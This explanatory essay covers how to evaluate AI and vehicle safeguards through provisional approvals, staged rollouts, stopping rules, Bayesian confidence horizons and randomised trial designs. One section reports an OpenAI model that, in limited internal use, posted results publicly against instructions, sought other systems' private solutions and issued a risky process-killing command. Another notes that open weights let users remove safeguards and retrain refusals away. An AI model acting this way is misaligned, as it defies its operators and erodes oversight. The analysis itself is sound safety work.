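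Weak comparisons are easier to prevent than to correct. A regulator can choose or approve the control group and main outcome, and require the company to publish the plan before it has results. Zapp and colleagues cite a finding that only 9% of DiGA makers had made their study protocols public. Without the protocol, a reader can't tell whether the published paper reports the outcome the company originally meant to measure.

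Reluctance to withdraw an approval depends heavily on what happens if nobody acts. A provisional DiGA listing ends unless the maker delivers the required evidence, whereas an accelerated drug approval continues until the FDA manages to end it, as happened with Makena. The comparison is a little unfair to the FDA, because taking a cancer drug from a dying patient is much harder than removing a tinnitus app. But a safeguard like the banner is closer to the app, and there is no good reason for its approval to continue if the required study never arrives.

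### Provisional terms for the detector

Suppose that an operator has a million adult users and a reasonable safety case for the banner. A provisional approval could read:

| Question | Terms |
|---|---|
| Use | The operator may show the banner to 250,000 adults for 12 months. It may not include children or send alerts to anyone except the user. |
| Study | Another 250,000 adults, chosen by the same lottery, don't get the banner. A week after first flagging someone in either group, the operator asks whether they have contacted a crisis service, and then gives them the helpline number. An outside evaluator publishes the plan before launch. |
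| Dates | The survey is ready before the first banner appears. Half the answers are due by month 5 and the results by month 10. |
| Payment | The operator deposits the full cost of the study with the evaluator before launch. It may not advertise the detector as proven. |
| Success | If more people with the banner contacted a crisis service, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain, the operator may apply to extend it to other adults. |
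| Unclear result | The same users may keep the banner for six more months while the study continues. Nobody else gets it. |
| Negative or late result | The approval ends, and the operator replaces the banner with a permanent helpline link. |
| Publication | The evaluator publishes the results, whatever they are. |

Ten months should be enough, though only just if few people answer. Suppose that 2% of at-risk users would contact a crisis service within a week anyway, and that the banner doubles this. With the accuracy assumed earlier, only about 12% of alerts are right. If the people flagged by mistake never call, contacts rise from 0.24% to 0.48% of everyone flagged. The formula for comparing deaths also works here, with people in place of person-years:

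2.8² × (0.0024 + 0.0048) / (0.0048 − 0.0024)² = 9,800 answers in each group

If one person in five answers the survey, the operator has to invite about 98,000 flagged users. Half a million users generate about 5,700 alerts a week, so reaching that number takes about 17 weeks if every alert concerns a new person, and twice as long if half of them concern people flagged before. If only one in ten answers, those periods double, and the longer one exceeds a year. The operator should test the survey on a few hundred users before anyone sets the dates.

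The survey is the weakest part of the plan. People who saw the banner may be more willing to answer than people who didn't, or more likely to remember a call, which would bias the result much as uneven dropout did in the German trials. The evaluator should report response rates for both groups and check whether plausible differences between respondents and nonrespondents could account for the whole effect. Contact with a crisis service is also a surrogate outcome, so success only lets the operator apply to extend the banner to other adults.

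An unclear result doesn't end the banner's approval, because removing the banner might lead to deaths. For the detector that calls the police, an unclear result should count as a failure. The fixed helpline link is there partly because laws like California's SB 243 don't let an operator simply switch off its only referral system when the approval ends.

If the regulator allowed the chatbot onto the market only because it had the detector, ending the approval has to mean closing the chatbot as well. Closing a companion that people have talked to every day for a year would distress many of them, including some who are already at risk. So the regulator should limit the chatbot to the number of users the study needs, tell them at the start that it may close, and require the operator to pay for human support if it does.

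## Widening use in stages

An operator with provisional approval to show the banner to 250,000 adults can start with a smaller group. In a *staged rollout*, an operator releases a safeguard to successively larger groups, and each step depends on results from the last. If the banner has a serious flaw, a few thousand people may see it before the operator switches it off, instead of all 250,000.

### Planning the stages

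Before launch, the operator has to decide who enters each stage, what staff will watch, and which results would justify the next stage. With the accuracy assumed earlier, a plan for the detector might look like this:

| Stage | Adults who can see the banner | What staff watch | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | 2,500 | Whether each banner appears properly and its helpline link works | About 57 banners without a technical failure, and a successful rehearsal of switching the banner off |
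| Weeks 3–6 | 25,000 | The share of alerts that are right, in a sample of 400 that clinicians check | At least 9% are right, against the 12% that tests predicted |
| Week 7 onwards | 250,000 | The survey about contact with crisis services | The result of the study |

The two-week stage can catch only gross faults. A run of 57 banners without a failure rules out failure rates above about 5%, and only about four of the 2,500 users would be at risk in a given week. The stage is still worth having, because within days it would reveal a dead link or a banner that covers the whole screen. The small stages use six weeks of the ten months allowed for the study. If the survey then takes 34 weeks, the operator will finish with about three weeks to spare.

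The operator also needs a *stopping rule*, a condition set in advance for pausing or reversing the rollout. It might switch off the banner for everyone if a conversation reaches someone outside the company, if the helpline link fails for more than an hour, or if a clinician concludes that the banner made a user's crisis worse. The rule needs to be set in advance because, once the banner is running, its supporters can find reasons not to count a particular incident.

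Software engineers call a small initial release a "canary". In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) says every canary should have an explicit stop condition and someone with explicit authority to stop it. He also says the version on trial should stay the same throughout. An operator that rewrites the banner in week four has no track record for the new version and should at least repeat the stage. Lonkar hasn't tried his scheme on a real AI agent, but these requirements are sensible for any staged rollout.

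Reversal needs to be rehearsed too, since an untested switch may not work. Lonkar points out that restoring an earlier configuration doesn't undo what the system has already done to the outside world. Nobody can reverse a police visit, for example, so in the early stages a clinician should approve every call from the detector that contacts the police.

### Looking at the results every week

Staff will want to check the figures every week, but repeated checks make it more likely that the operator will stop the rollout by mistake. Suppose the operator compares how many users leave the chatbot with and without the banner, and stops the rollout if the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. If the banner makes no difference, a single check has a 5% chance of stopping the rollout. Five equally spaced checks raise that chance to 14%, ten to 19%, and twenty to 25%. The chance is lower than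 the 64% for twenty separate trials because each check mostly reuses data from the one before. An operator that never stops checking will eventually find a significant difference even if the banner has no effect.

The same thing happens with good results. If the operator ends the study in the first week that the banner looks effective, chance has probably inflated that week's result, and the operator will overestimate the benefit.

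One remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and make each one stricter. With five checks, a threshold of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall chance of a mistake at 5%. Many medical trials instead use a threshold that starts extremely strict and loosens to nearly 5% by the final check, so only a dramatic result ends the trial early.

If the operator doesn't know how many checks it will make, it can divide the 5% among an endless series of them. Check number *j* gets a share of

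5% × 6 / (π² j²)

which is 3.0% for the first check, 0.76% for the second and 0.34% for the third. All the shares together add up to exactly 5%. Lonkar divides the permitted error in this way among successive versions of an AI agent. For continuous monitoring, he also mentions confidence sequences, which are ranges that remain valid however often someone looks at them. They are wider than an ordinary confidence interval at any given moment, so the operator needs more data to reach a conclusion.

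The rule can set different standards of evidence for good and bad results. For the detector that calls the police, the operator should accept many mistaken stops to catch real harm early. A mistaken stop matters more for the banner, because it takes help away from people. Some events, such as a leaked conversation, justify stopping after a single occurrence.

### How much further use a clean record supports

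Suppose a programming fault in the detector could send a user's conversation to someone outside the company. Engineers have reviewed the code, and the operator is 90% sure it contains no such fault. In the early stages, the detector reads a million conversations without a leak. The operator wants to know how many more the detector can read before the risk becomes too high.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which assumes no knowledge at the start, gives a 1/(1 + 5) chance, or about 17%, of getting through another five million conversations without a leak. But the operator does know something, because its engineers have reviewed the code. Bishop and colleagues combine such knowledge with the clean record, using a method called *conservative Bayesian inference*. Bayesian inference starts with a probability, called the prior, and updates it as evidence arrives. It normally requires a prior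 for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. The conservative version requires only the part of the prior that the assessor can justify, and assumes the worst about the rest.

Call the prior probability that there is no dangerous fault *P*. The system has completed *n* uses without a mishap, and the operator wants to allow *kn* more. If there is no fault, the system is certain to get through them. If there is a fault, each use has some unknown chance *q* of a mishap. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the record so far, which is (1 − q)ⁿ. Its chance of getting through both the record and the further uses is then xᵏ⁺¹. By Bayes' theorem:

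chance of no mishap in the next kn uses = (P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P)x)

Nobody knows x, so the operator uses whichever value gives the lowest answer. If x is close to 0, the fault causes mishaps so often that one would almost certainly have happened already. If x is close to 1, the fault is so rare that it will probably cause no trouble in the next kn uses either. The worst value lies in between. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, it is about 0.69:

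(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69⁶) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) = 0.911 / 0.969 = 0.94

A million clean conversations therefore support about 94% confidence that there will be no leak in the next five million. In this worst case, the clean record lowers the probability of a fault only from 10% to 7.1%. A system with that fault would have an 84% chance of a leak during the next five million conversations, so the overall chance of a leak is 84% of 7.1%, or about 6%. Spreading the initial 10% probability over several values of x can't lower the confidence further, because a ratio of two averages is never smaller than the smallest of the individual ratios.

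Bishop and colleagues call the amount of future use for which the record supports a required confidence the *confidence horizon*. The table shows how high the prior has to be for horizons of different lengths:

| Further use, as a multiple of the clean record | Prior needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 times | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
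| 3 times | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| The same amount | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| One fifth | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

An operator that has a prior of 0.9 and requires 95% confidence can therefore allow three million more conversations instead of five million. If those also pass without a leak, the record grows to four million conversations, and the operator can allow another twelve million.

### When the number of users is growing

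The confidence horizon is an amount of use, but managers plan in months. If the number of users stays constant, two months without a mishap give a horizon of ten more months when k = 5.

Growth shortens the horizon in calendar time, because more users get through the same number of conversations sooner. Suppose users join at a constant rate, starting from none, and each has the same number of conversations a month. The number of users is then proportional to the time *t* since the start, and total use is proportional to t². The horizon *h* ends when total use reaches k + 1 times its present level:

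(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t

For k = 5, the horizon is 1.45 times the time that has passed. A year without a leak supports about another 17 months. The rate at which users join does not affect this, as long as it is constant.

A sudden increase in that rate can shorten the horizon a lot. Bishop and colleagues imagine a company that runs five autonomous vehicles for 24 months in a restricted place such as a mine. With k = 5, the record would support another ten years of operation with the same five vehicles. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. A chatbot operator planning a big advertising campaign should do this calculation first, because the horizon is also the time it has to decide whether to continue.

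### What the prior contributes

Prior evidence can also shorten Kalra and Paddock's road test of 275 million miles without a death. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles would be enough for the same 95% confidence if a company were already 90% confident that its cars were a hundred times safer than the average human driver.

The saving comes from the odds. A prior of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the cars are safe, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. In the worst case, cars that miss the target only just miss it, with about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The safe cars would have a hundredth of that rate, so the difference is about 1.08 per 100 million. The number of clean miles needed is:

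ln(19/9) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million

If the company were only 50% confident beforehand, the odds would start at 1 to 1. It would then need ln(19) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸), or about 273 million miles, which would eliminate nearly all of the saving.

The leak example is just as sensitive to the prior. With a prior of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the same million conversations support only 65% confidence about the next five million. The operator's engineers have an obvious reason to prefer 0.9. Bishop and colleagues warn that expensive, carefully checked systems have gone into operation with a surprisingly high chance of failure. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. An outside reviewer should therefore set the prior, preferably after looking at how often similar reviews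 have missed faults.

Bishop and colleagues concede that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air". The answer depends more on the prior as the horizon gets longer. For a horizon 100 times as long as the record, 95% confidence requires a prior of almost 0.95, so the record adds almost nothing.

They also concede that few systems have a realistic chance of being free of dangerous faults. A simple safety monitor for a mining truck might, but the software that drives a car through a city doesn't. The method suits the leak because ordinary code that an engineer can read controls where conversations go. It would be useless for the detector's missed cases, since everyone expects the detector to miss some people.

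For cars, Bishop and colleagues replace "no fault" with "a very low accident rate" and use the same formula for a short time. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that accidents occur no more than once in 100 million kilometres and wants to be 90% confident that a test period will pass without one, which gives k = 3. The company could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. This works for roughly the first million kilometres, because the chance of an accident over that distance is only 1% even at the highest permitted rate. After that the approximation gets worse, and the company needs other evidence that the rate is even lower.

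Under this method, a single accident also reduces confidence to zero. This is reasonable at an early stage, because a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be a strong warning. But a car that meets a target of one accident in 100 million kilometres still has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million, and about a 50% chance by 70 million. Bishop and colleagues accept that their method can't distinguish bad luck from an unsafe car at that point. Ordinary statistics can do so only much later, after enough accidents to estimate a rate.

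### When the record misleads

The method assumes that future uses resemble past ones. Driving a car only in summer provides little evidence about how it handles ice, and one test car can't be driven in every region where the company plans to sell. Early chatbot users may differ from those who join later, especially if they volunteered. Choosing early users at random from all adult users helps, but a rollout that begins in June still provides little evidence about how people will use the chatbot in December.

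Like the simpler rule for clean records, the method assumes that the system itself stays the same. Bishop and colleagues therefore expect their calculation to hold for consumer vehicles only between upgrades, unless the company can show that an upgrade doesn't make the vehicle less safe.

Individual uses may not be independent either. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies assessors who suspect that one success makes the next more likely. It shows that if such an assessor starts with too little confidence, a growing record of successes can eventually make them less confident that the system is safe. This is because a very long run of successes may mean that the system has been working in easy conditions and would fail in harder ones. For example, a million conversations from two quiet weeks might all follow the same path through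 the code and never reach a faulty path that runs only when a server fails.

A record can also leave out details that matter. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, but many logs record only that it failed. The missing detail makes no difference to their results until the first failure, after which it can make a very large one. In one illustrative case, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. To regain 95% confidence, an assessor who accounts for the type of failure needs about 10 trillion further decisions without a failure, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores it.

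In another version, the assessor can't rule out that a sufficiently reliable monitor would make only one type of mistake. In the worst case, all of the assessor's confidence rests on the possibility that the monitor never misses a danger. A single missed danger rules that out, and no further record is long enough to restore the confidence. Assuming the worst about a log that doesn't separate the two types of mistake can therefore still give results that are, in Salako and Muhammad's words, "dangerously optimistic". The detector's operator should at least record missed users and false alarms separately, which takes little extra work if done from the start.

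### The people in the first stage

Philip Koopman, an American specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, objects to the whole approach, though he used to be more favourable. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) listed phased deployment among promising ways to deal with the difficulty of testing such vehicles. But in his 2022 talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, he argues that using a period without mishaps to justify the next period of testing exposes other road users to undue risk. He extends the criticism to arguments that start from a system being "probably perfect", as Bishop and colleagues' method does, and to companies that release updates in phases.

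The arithmetic partly supports him. The 94% applies only once the first million conversations have passed without a leak. In the same worst case, the chance of a leak during that first million was 3%, and a more frequent fault could have pushed it close to 10%. The calculation also depends on the safety argument behind the prior. *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2023) makes a similar point about a system whose safety case claims at most one mishap in a million trips. If there is a 90% chance that the safety case is right, the real risk on the first trip could be as high as about 10%. A clean record lowers that risk only for later passengers.

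A staged rollout can limit how many people a faulty system harms, because it gives the operator a chance to stop after the first victim instead of the hundredth. This is a good reason to use stages, but they don't make the system less likely to harm someone eventually.

Koopman proposes basing each expansion on the safety case instead of the amount of testing. As Bishop and colleagues describe his earlier work, the company would keep monitoring both accidents and warning signs, and revise the safety case as it learned from them. For the detector, this would mean checking the safety case's assumptions at every stage. If users in distress stopped confiding in the chatbot, an important assumption would have failed, and the operator should stop even if it knew of no one who had been harmed.

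This is a better basis for expansion than a clean record alone, and the two work well together. It doesn't remove the risk to the first users, because some assumptions are about how people react and can be tested only with those users. So Koopman's objection is strongest when the possible harm is severe and falls on people who never agreed to take part, such as pedestrians near a driverless car. It is much weaker for the banner, because the first users face a small risk and some of them may benefit.

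Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that reducing average harm is only the starting point for deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough. By the same standard, if a detector saved several lives but exposed one user's private conversations, its operator would still have to fix the leak.

### A rollout that OpenAI reversed

OpenAI's July 2026 account describes a limited stage that worked as intended. The company had built a general-purpose model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let its staff use the model on a limited scale and monitored its actions. The model soon acted in ways the company had not expected from its tests.

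In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, but it posted them on GitHub, as the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked. In another, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI's controls mostly judged one action at a time, and each step in a long task can look acceptable even when the whole sequence isn't.

OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it for the user to inspect. With these safeguards in place, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported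 no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

Pausing was a good decision, but OpenAI judged its own work throughout. It chose the cases, built the safeguards, rated the severity of what they missed and decided that access could resume. It doesn't report how many replays it ran or what share of unwanted actions the safeguards caught, and it mentions no stopping rule set in advance. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. An outside reviewer might have rated that differently. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same misbehaviour in a replay, so a replay without an incident doesn't prove that the new safeguards prevented one.

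The episode also shows how an internal stage can affect people outside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The post did no obvious harm because it contained a useful technique. If it had contained a password or a user's private messages, closing it would have been just as ineffective.

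### Permits for driverless vehicles

California requires autonomous vehicle companies to go through stages. Under rules announced in April 2026 in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer first tests with a driver in the vehicle, then without one, and only then can apply for commercial deployment. Automotive Fleet reports that a manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles in each of the two test phases, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and prepare a safety case. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), at least 200,000 of the million test miles required for heavy vehicles must be driven in California.

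These distances are far too short to show that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver. A car that injured people nearly 80 times as often as the average driver would still have a 5% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury. The mileage can reveal a car that is plainly unfit for the road, but the rest of the argument has to come from the safety case. A test driver in the early miles partly answers Koopman's objection, as long as the driver keeps paying attention.

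Dnistran reports in *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California* that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits for heavy vehicles in 2026. Their trucks need a safety driver and generally have to avoid roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less.

The rules also let officials scale back use. Covington says the department can revoke a permit if a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define, or an "imminent hazard". Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* adds that the department can impose narrower restrictions on a company's operations. Local emergency officials can also order vehicles out of an area, and the manufacturer has to direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

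In November 2026, the California DMV reversed part of an already commercial rollout by banning Waymo's cars from state freeways as an imminent hazard (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The cars had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A regulator that could only revoke the whole permit might have hesitated longer. The ban also shows why a company shouldn't simply add up its miles, because millions of uneventful miles elsewhere are weak evidence of safety in a construction zone.

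Waymo's record is now long enough to support some conclusions about injuries, but not about deaths. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) reports 96 million miles with passengers. At the average rate for American drivers, there would be about one death over that distance, with a 35% chance of none. A record without deaths would therefore be unsurprising even if the cars were no safer than human drivers.

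### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could pause its model because the model ran on computers the company controlled. Some developers instead publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. This makes a staged rollout of the weights nearly impossible, because even if the developer gives them to only 100 people, any one of those people can pass them on to everyone else. The developer also can't see what most users do with the model, so it has little to monitor. If it discovers a danger, it can delete the files from its own website or publish a corrected version, but it can't delete other people's copies or make anyone install the correction.

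Safeguards are also easier to remove once a chatbot's weights are published. The chatbot's detector is a separate program on the operator's servers, so someone who runs the chatbot from the published weights can leave it out. The developer can train the chatbot itself to refuse dangerous requests, but users can retrain it to comply.

A developer can offer a model through its own service in stages before publishing the weights. This would reveal some problems while the developer could still fix them. But a year without incidents on that service is evidence about the model with its filters, monitoring and account bans in place, and people who download the weights can run the model without them. A confidence horizon doesn't help much either, since it is used to schedule a decision about whether to continue, and the developer no longer has that choice after publication. Before publishing, the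 developer should therefore test the model with its safeguards removed and ask whether the harm would be acceptable if nobody could ever withdraw the model.

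## Measuring the effect during the rollout

A year without a leak or a dead link shows that a banner's mishaps are absent or rare, but the banner may still help nobody. Showing that it helps requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) argues similarly that what matters for chatbots in general is whether they make things better or worse, not whether tragedies occur.

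A staged rollout is a good opportunity for such a comparison, because for a while some users have the banner and others don't. The operator has to plan the comparison before the first stage, since it can't later change which users got the banner first.

### Trials that resemble ordinary use

In 1967 the statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch argued that most medical trials mix two purposes. An *explanatory* trial tests how a treatment works, while a *pragmatic* trial helps people choose between treatments under ordinary conditions.

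*Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* recounts an example in which doctors want to know whether 30 days of chemotherapy make a tumour more sensitive to radiotherapy. In an explanatory trial, patients who get only radiotherapy also wait until day 31 to start it, so that the chemotherapy is the only difference between the groups. In a pragmatic trial, the radiotherapy-only patients start at once, because no doctor would make them wait in practice. If waiting is harmful, the chemotherapy could look good in the first trial and bad in the second, and both results would be correct.

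An explanatory trial of the detector might show the comparison group a blank banner of the same size, to separate the effect of the helpline number from the effect of an interruption. A pragmatic trial would leave the comparison group's chatbot unchanged. The operator needs the pragmatic trial because it is deciding whether to use the banner.

Most trials fall somewhere between the two types. A tool called PRECIS-2, which Loudon, Zwarenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Matching trial design decisions*, say they developed with more than 80 trial specialists, helps researchers see where theirs falls. They score nine features from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). For the detector, the extremes might look like this:

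| Feature | Explanatory | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with recent suicidal thoughts and no other illness | All adult users |
| Recruitment | Invitations from clinics | Ordinary use of the app |
| Setting | A research centre | Wherever people use the chatbot |
| Organisation | Extra counsellors on the crisis line | The usual counsellors |
| Flexibility in delivery | Researchers check every banner | The operator runs it like any other feature |
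| Flexibility in adherence | Researchers ask people to read it | Users can close it |
| Follow-up | Weekly interviews | One short survey |
| Primary outcome | Time spent reading the banner | Contact with a crisis service |
| Primary analysis | People who read the banner | Everyone assigned to either group |

The last row is easy to get wrong. People who read the banner are probably more willing to seek help than people who close it, so comparing only the readers with the other group would make a useless banner look effective. The usual remedy is *intention-to-treat* analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. In a trial of the drug anturane, the result was no longer statistically significant when a reanalysis included patients the original analysis had left out.

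### A random holdback group

The simplest design is a *holdback group*, a set of users who temporarily don't receive the safeguard. The operator assigns users at random to this group or to one that receives the safeguard, then measures the safeguard's effect by comparing the same outcome in both. The provisional approval described earlier uses this design, with 250,000 adults in each group.

The closest real trial took place on Koko, an online peer-support service. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock describe it in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*. They randomly assigned 39,450 people to groups at sign-up, using the tool with which Koko normally tests things like colour schemes. Classifiers, helped by human moderators in doubtful cases, then identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services. In one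 group, Koko also asked people how likely they were to use the list, and briefly addressed the concerns of those who were reluctant. For instance, it told people who feared a police visit that fewer than 1% of calls lead to one.

Several hours later, Koko asked people whether they had tried any of the services. Reported use was 23% higher in the group with the extra step. This is encouraging, but only 41.3% answered, and Morris is a co-founder of Koko. Response rates were nearly equal in the two groups, which makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. The trial also provides no evidence about people the classifiers missed. In a separate test, the classifiers had missed 36% of crisis posts.

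The earlier sample-size calculation for the detector's survey assumed that people flagged by mistake never call a crisis service. Some flagged users told Koko that it had misunderstood them, yet about 41% of those who later answered a survey said they had used a crisis service. Some of them may have been in a crisis and denied it, so a small pilot could check the assumption.

A holdback design assumes that users with the safeguard don't affect users without it. That assumption fails if people share the helpline number or discuss the banner online. Suppose 4% of at-risk users with the banner contact a crisis service and 2% would do so without it. If word of mouth raises the 2% to 2.5%, the operator needs nearly twice as many answers to detect the smaller difference.

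The comparison can also fail if users learn to avoid the phrases that trigger the banner, because the flagged users in the two groups are then no longer comparable. The operator should follow each person from their first alert, before the banner could affect what they write.

The holdback group, which doesn't see the banner, can be smaller than the group that does. With the figures assumed for the survey, equal groups require about 19,600 answers, half of them from people without the banner. If only 10% of users are in the holdback group, the operator needs about 40,000 answers, but only 4,000 from people without the banner. A large service can therefore withhold the banner from fewer people by including more people in the study.

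### Releasing the banner region by region

Sometimes an operator can't assign the safeguard user by user. For example, a crisis service may need to prepare its staff in each area before the banner sends them more callers. The operator can instead run a *stepped-wedge trial*, in which every region starts without the safeguard and the operator switches it on in one region after another, in random order, until all have it.

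Suppose the operator has four regions with 250,000 adult users each and switches on the banner in a new region every two months. Counsellors ask callers at the end of a conversation whether they use the chatbot. The table shows invented numbers of callers who say yes, with periods when the banner was on in bold:

| Region | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 | Months 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
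| A | 60 | **100** | **110** | **120** | **130** |
| B | 60 | 70 | **110** | **120** | **130** |
| C | 60 | 70 | 80 | **120** | **130** |
| D | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | **130** |

In these figures, the banner adds 30 callers per region in each period, but calls also rise by 10 per period for another reason, perhaps an advertising campaign by the crisis service. The bold figures average 120 and the others average 70. The difference of 50 overstates the banner's effect because most of the bold figures come from later periods. Comparing regions within the same period gives the correct effect, 30.

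This mistake is common. *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design* (2016) cites a review that found 67% of published stepped-wedge trials had not adjusted for such trends. Adjustment assumes that the trend would have been similar in every region. If a well-known person's suicide leads to more calls in region A just as the banner appears there, the adjusted estimate will wrongly count those extra calls as an effect of the banner.

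Randomising the order helps prevent managers from starting with the regions where they expect success. *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues, 2015) discusses researchers who considered randomising the order of hospital wards but decided against it for ethical and logistical reasons. With four regions, though, there are only 24 possible orders, so even if the banner did nothing, the order used would have a 1 in 24 chance of fitting the calls best. The operator would do better to divide its users into 12 or 20 smaller areas.

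People can also learn about the banner from another region before their own gets it. *Appropriate medication use in Dutch terminal care* describes a trial of prescribing software that uses a stepped wedge because the software can't be introduced everywhere at once. The design keeps any patient from being in both conditions and allows transition periods between them. The chatbot's operator could similarly exclude data from the first week after each switch.

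### Comparing two versions

An operator that doesn't want to leave anyone without help can give one version of a safeguard to half of its users and another version to the rest. The Koko trial worked this way, so everyone saw the crisis services.

Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tested Koko's idea on the website of the Dutch suicide helpline. They randomised 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts but were reluctant to contact the helpline to receive either a message tailored to the reason for their reluctance or the standard advice. Among those who finished, 33.1% of people given the tailored message clicked the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those given the standard advice, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet people who got the tailored message rated themselves as more likely to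 contact the helpline later, so measuring only intentions would have made the message look effective.

The Dutch and Koko results don't necessarily conflict. The users and messages were different, and Koko relied on people's own reports over several hours, while the Dutch study recorded an immediate click.

Comparing two versions can show which is better, but not whether either is better than nothing. A tie could mean that both banners save lives or that neither does. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin raises a related problem with experiments in which people used either a flattering chatbot or a less flattering one to discuss a personal conflict. Whether a chatbot harms someone depends on what they would have done otherwise, and few people would have used a less flattering version of the same chatbot instead.

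Choosing between two wordings that cost the same requires less evidence than proving that one works. Schwartz and Lellouch pointed out that if two treatments are equally good, choosing either is no mistake, so a pragmatic trial only has to prevent choosing the worse one. If one wording doubled the number of contacts, the operator would need about 3,400 answers per group to have a 95% chance of choosing it, about a third as many as the original study needs.

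### Before and after

If the operator has already switched on the banner for everyone, it can still use an *interrupted time series*. The operator counts the calls each month for, say, a year before the change and a year after, then extends the earlier trend and checks whether the later counts depart from it.

The method has to account for the existing trend. If calls were already rising by five a month, the second year would average 60 more calls a month than the first even if the banner had no effect. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else affecting calls changed when the banner was introduced. Companies often break the second assumption by releasing several improvements together. A second series that the banner can't affect, such as calls to the same service from people who don't use the chatbot, can help detect this. If both series jump in the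 same month, the banner probably isn't the cause.

This is the weakest of the four designs because it can't rule out every coincidence. It is useful mainly when every user already has the safeguard, either because a law required it or because a manager didn't want to wait.

### Withholding help from people at risk

A serious objection to a holdback group is that the operator randomly withholds a helpline number from people it knows may be suicidal. Under the earlier guesses, about 35 of 250,000 users would die by suicide in a year, and the banner would prevent 4.5% of those deaths. Withholding it from all of them for a year would therefore result in one or two more deaths. The planned study would do less harm because it gives people the number after a week, but it would probably still do some.

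Armitage (1998), in *Attitudes in clinical trials*, describes this as a conflict between individual ethics, which concern the patient being treated, and collective ethics, which also concern future patients. A doctor who is sure that one treatment is better shouldn't assign patients to treatments at random, however much others would learn from the results.

The best defence of a holdback group is real uncertainty about whether the safeguard helps. People can be too certain that a kind-sounding measure does. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, for example, reports on an opinion paper about laws that make chatbots remind users they aren't human. Its argument is that such reminders could worsen the distress of isolated people. This may be wrong, but a legislature that requires the reminders without a comparison won't find out. The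 banner's effect is also uncertain, since it might make some users stop confiding in anyone. There must also be uncertainty about whether the safeguard is better than what the holdback group actually gets. In California, SB 243 requires a referral protocol, so that group would still need some other form of referral, and the trial would measure what the detector adds to it.

Limited capacity is another defence of a randomised rollout. If a crisis service can handle extra callers from only one region at a time, some people must wait, and a lottery is a fair way to decide who. But the software costs almost nothing to copy, so this argument works only if the shortage of counsellors is real. The operator shouldn't slow hiring to make a trial look ethical.

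Comparing two active versions of a safeguard avoids the problem but doesn't show whether either works better than no safeguard. That limitation is worth accepting once earlier evidence has shown that one version works. Without that evidence, using only such comparisons can keep a useless safeguard in place for decades.

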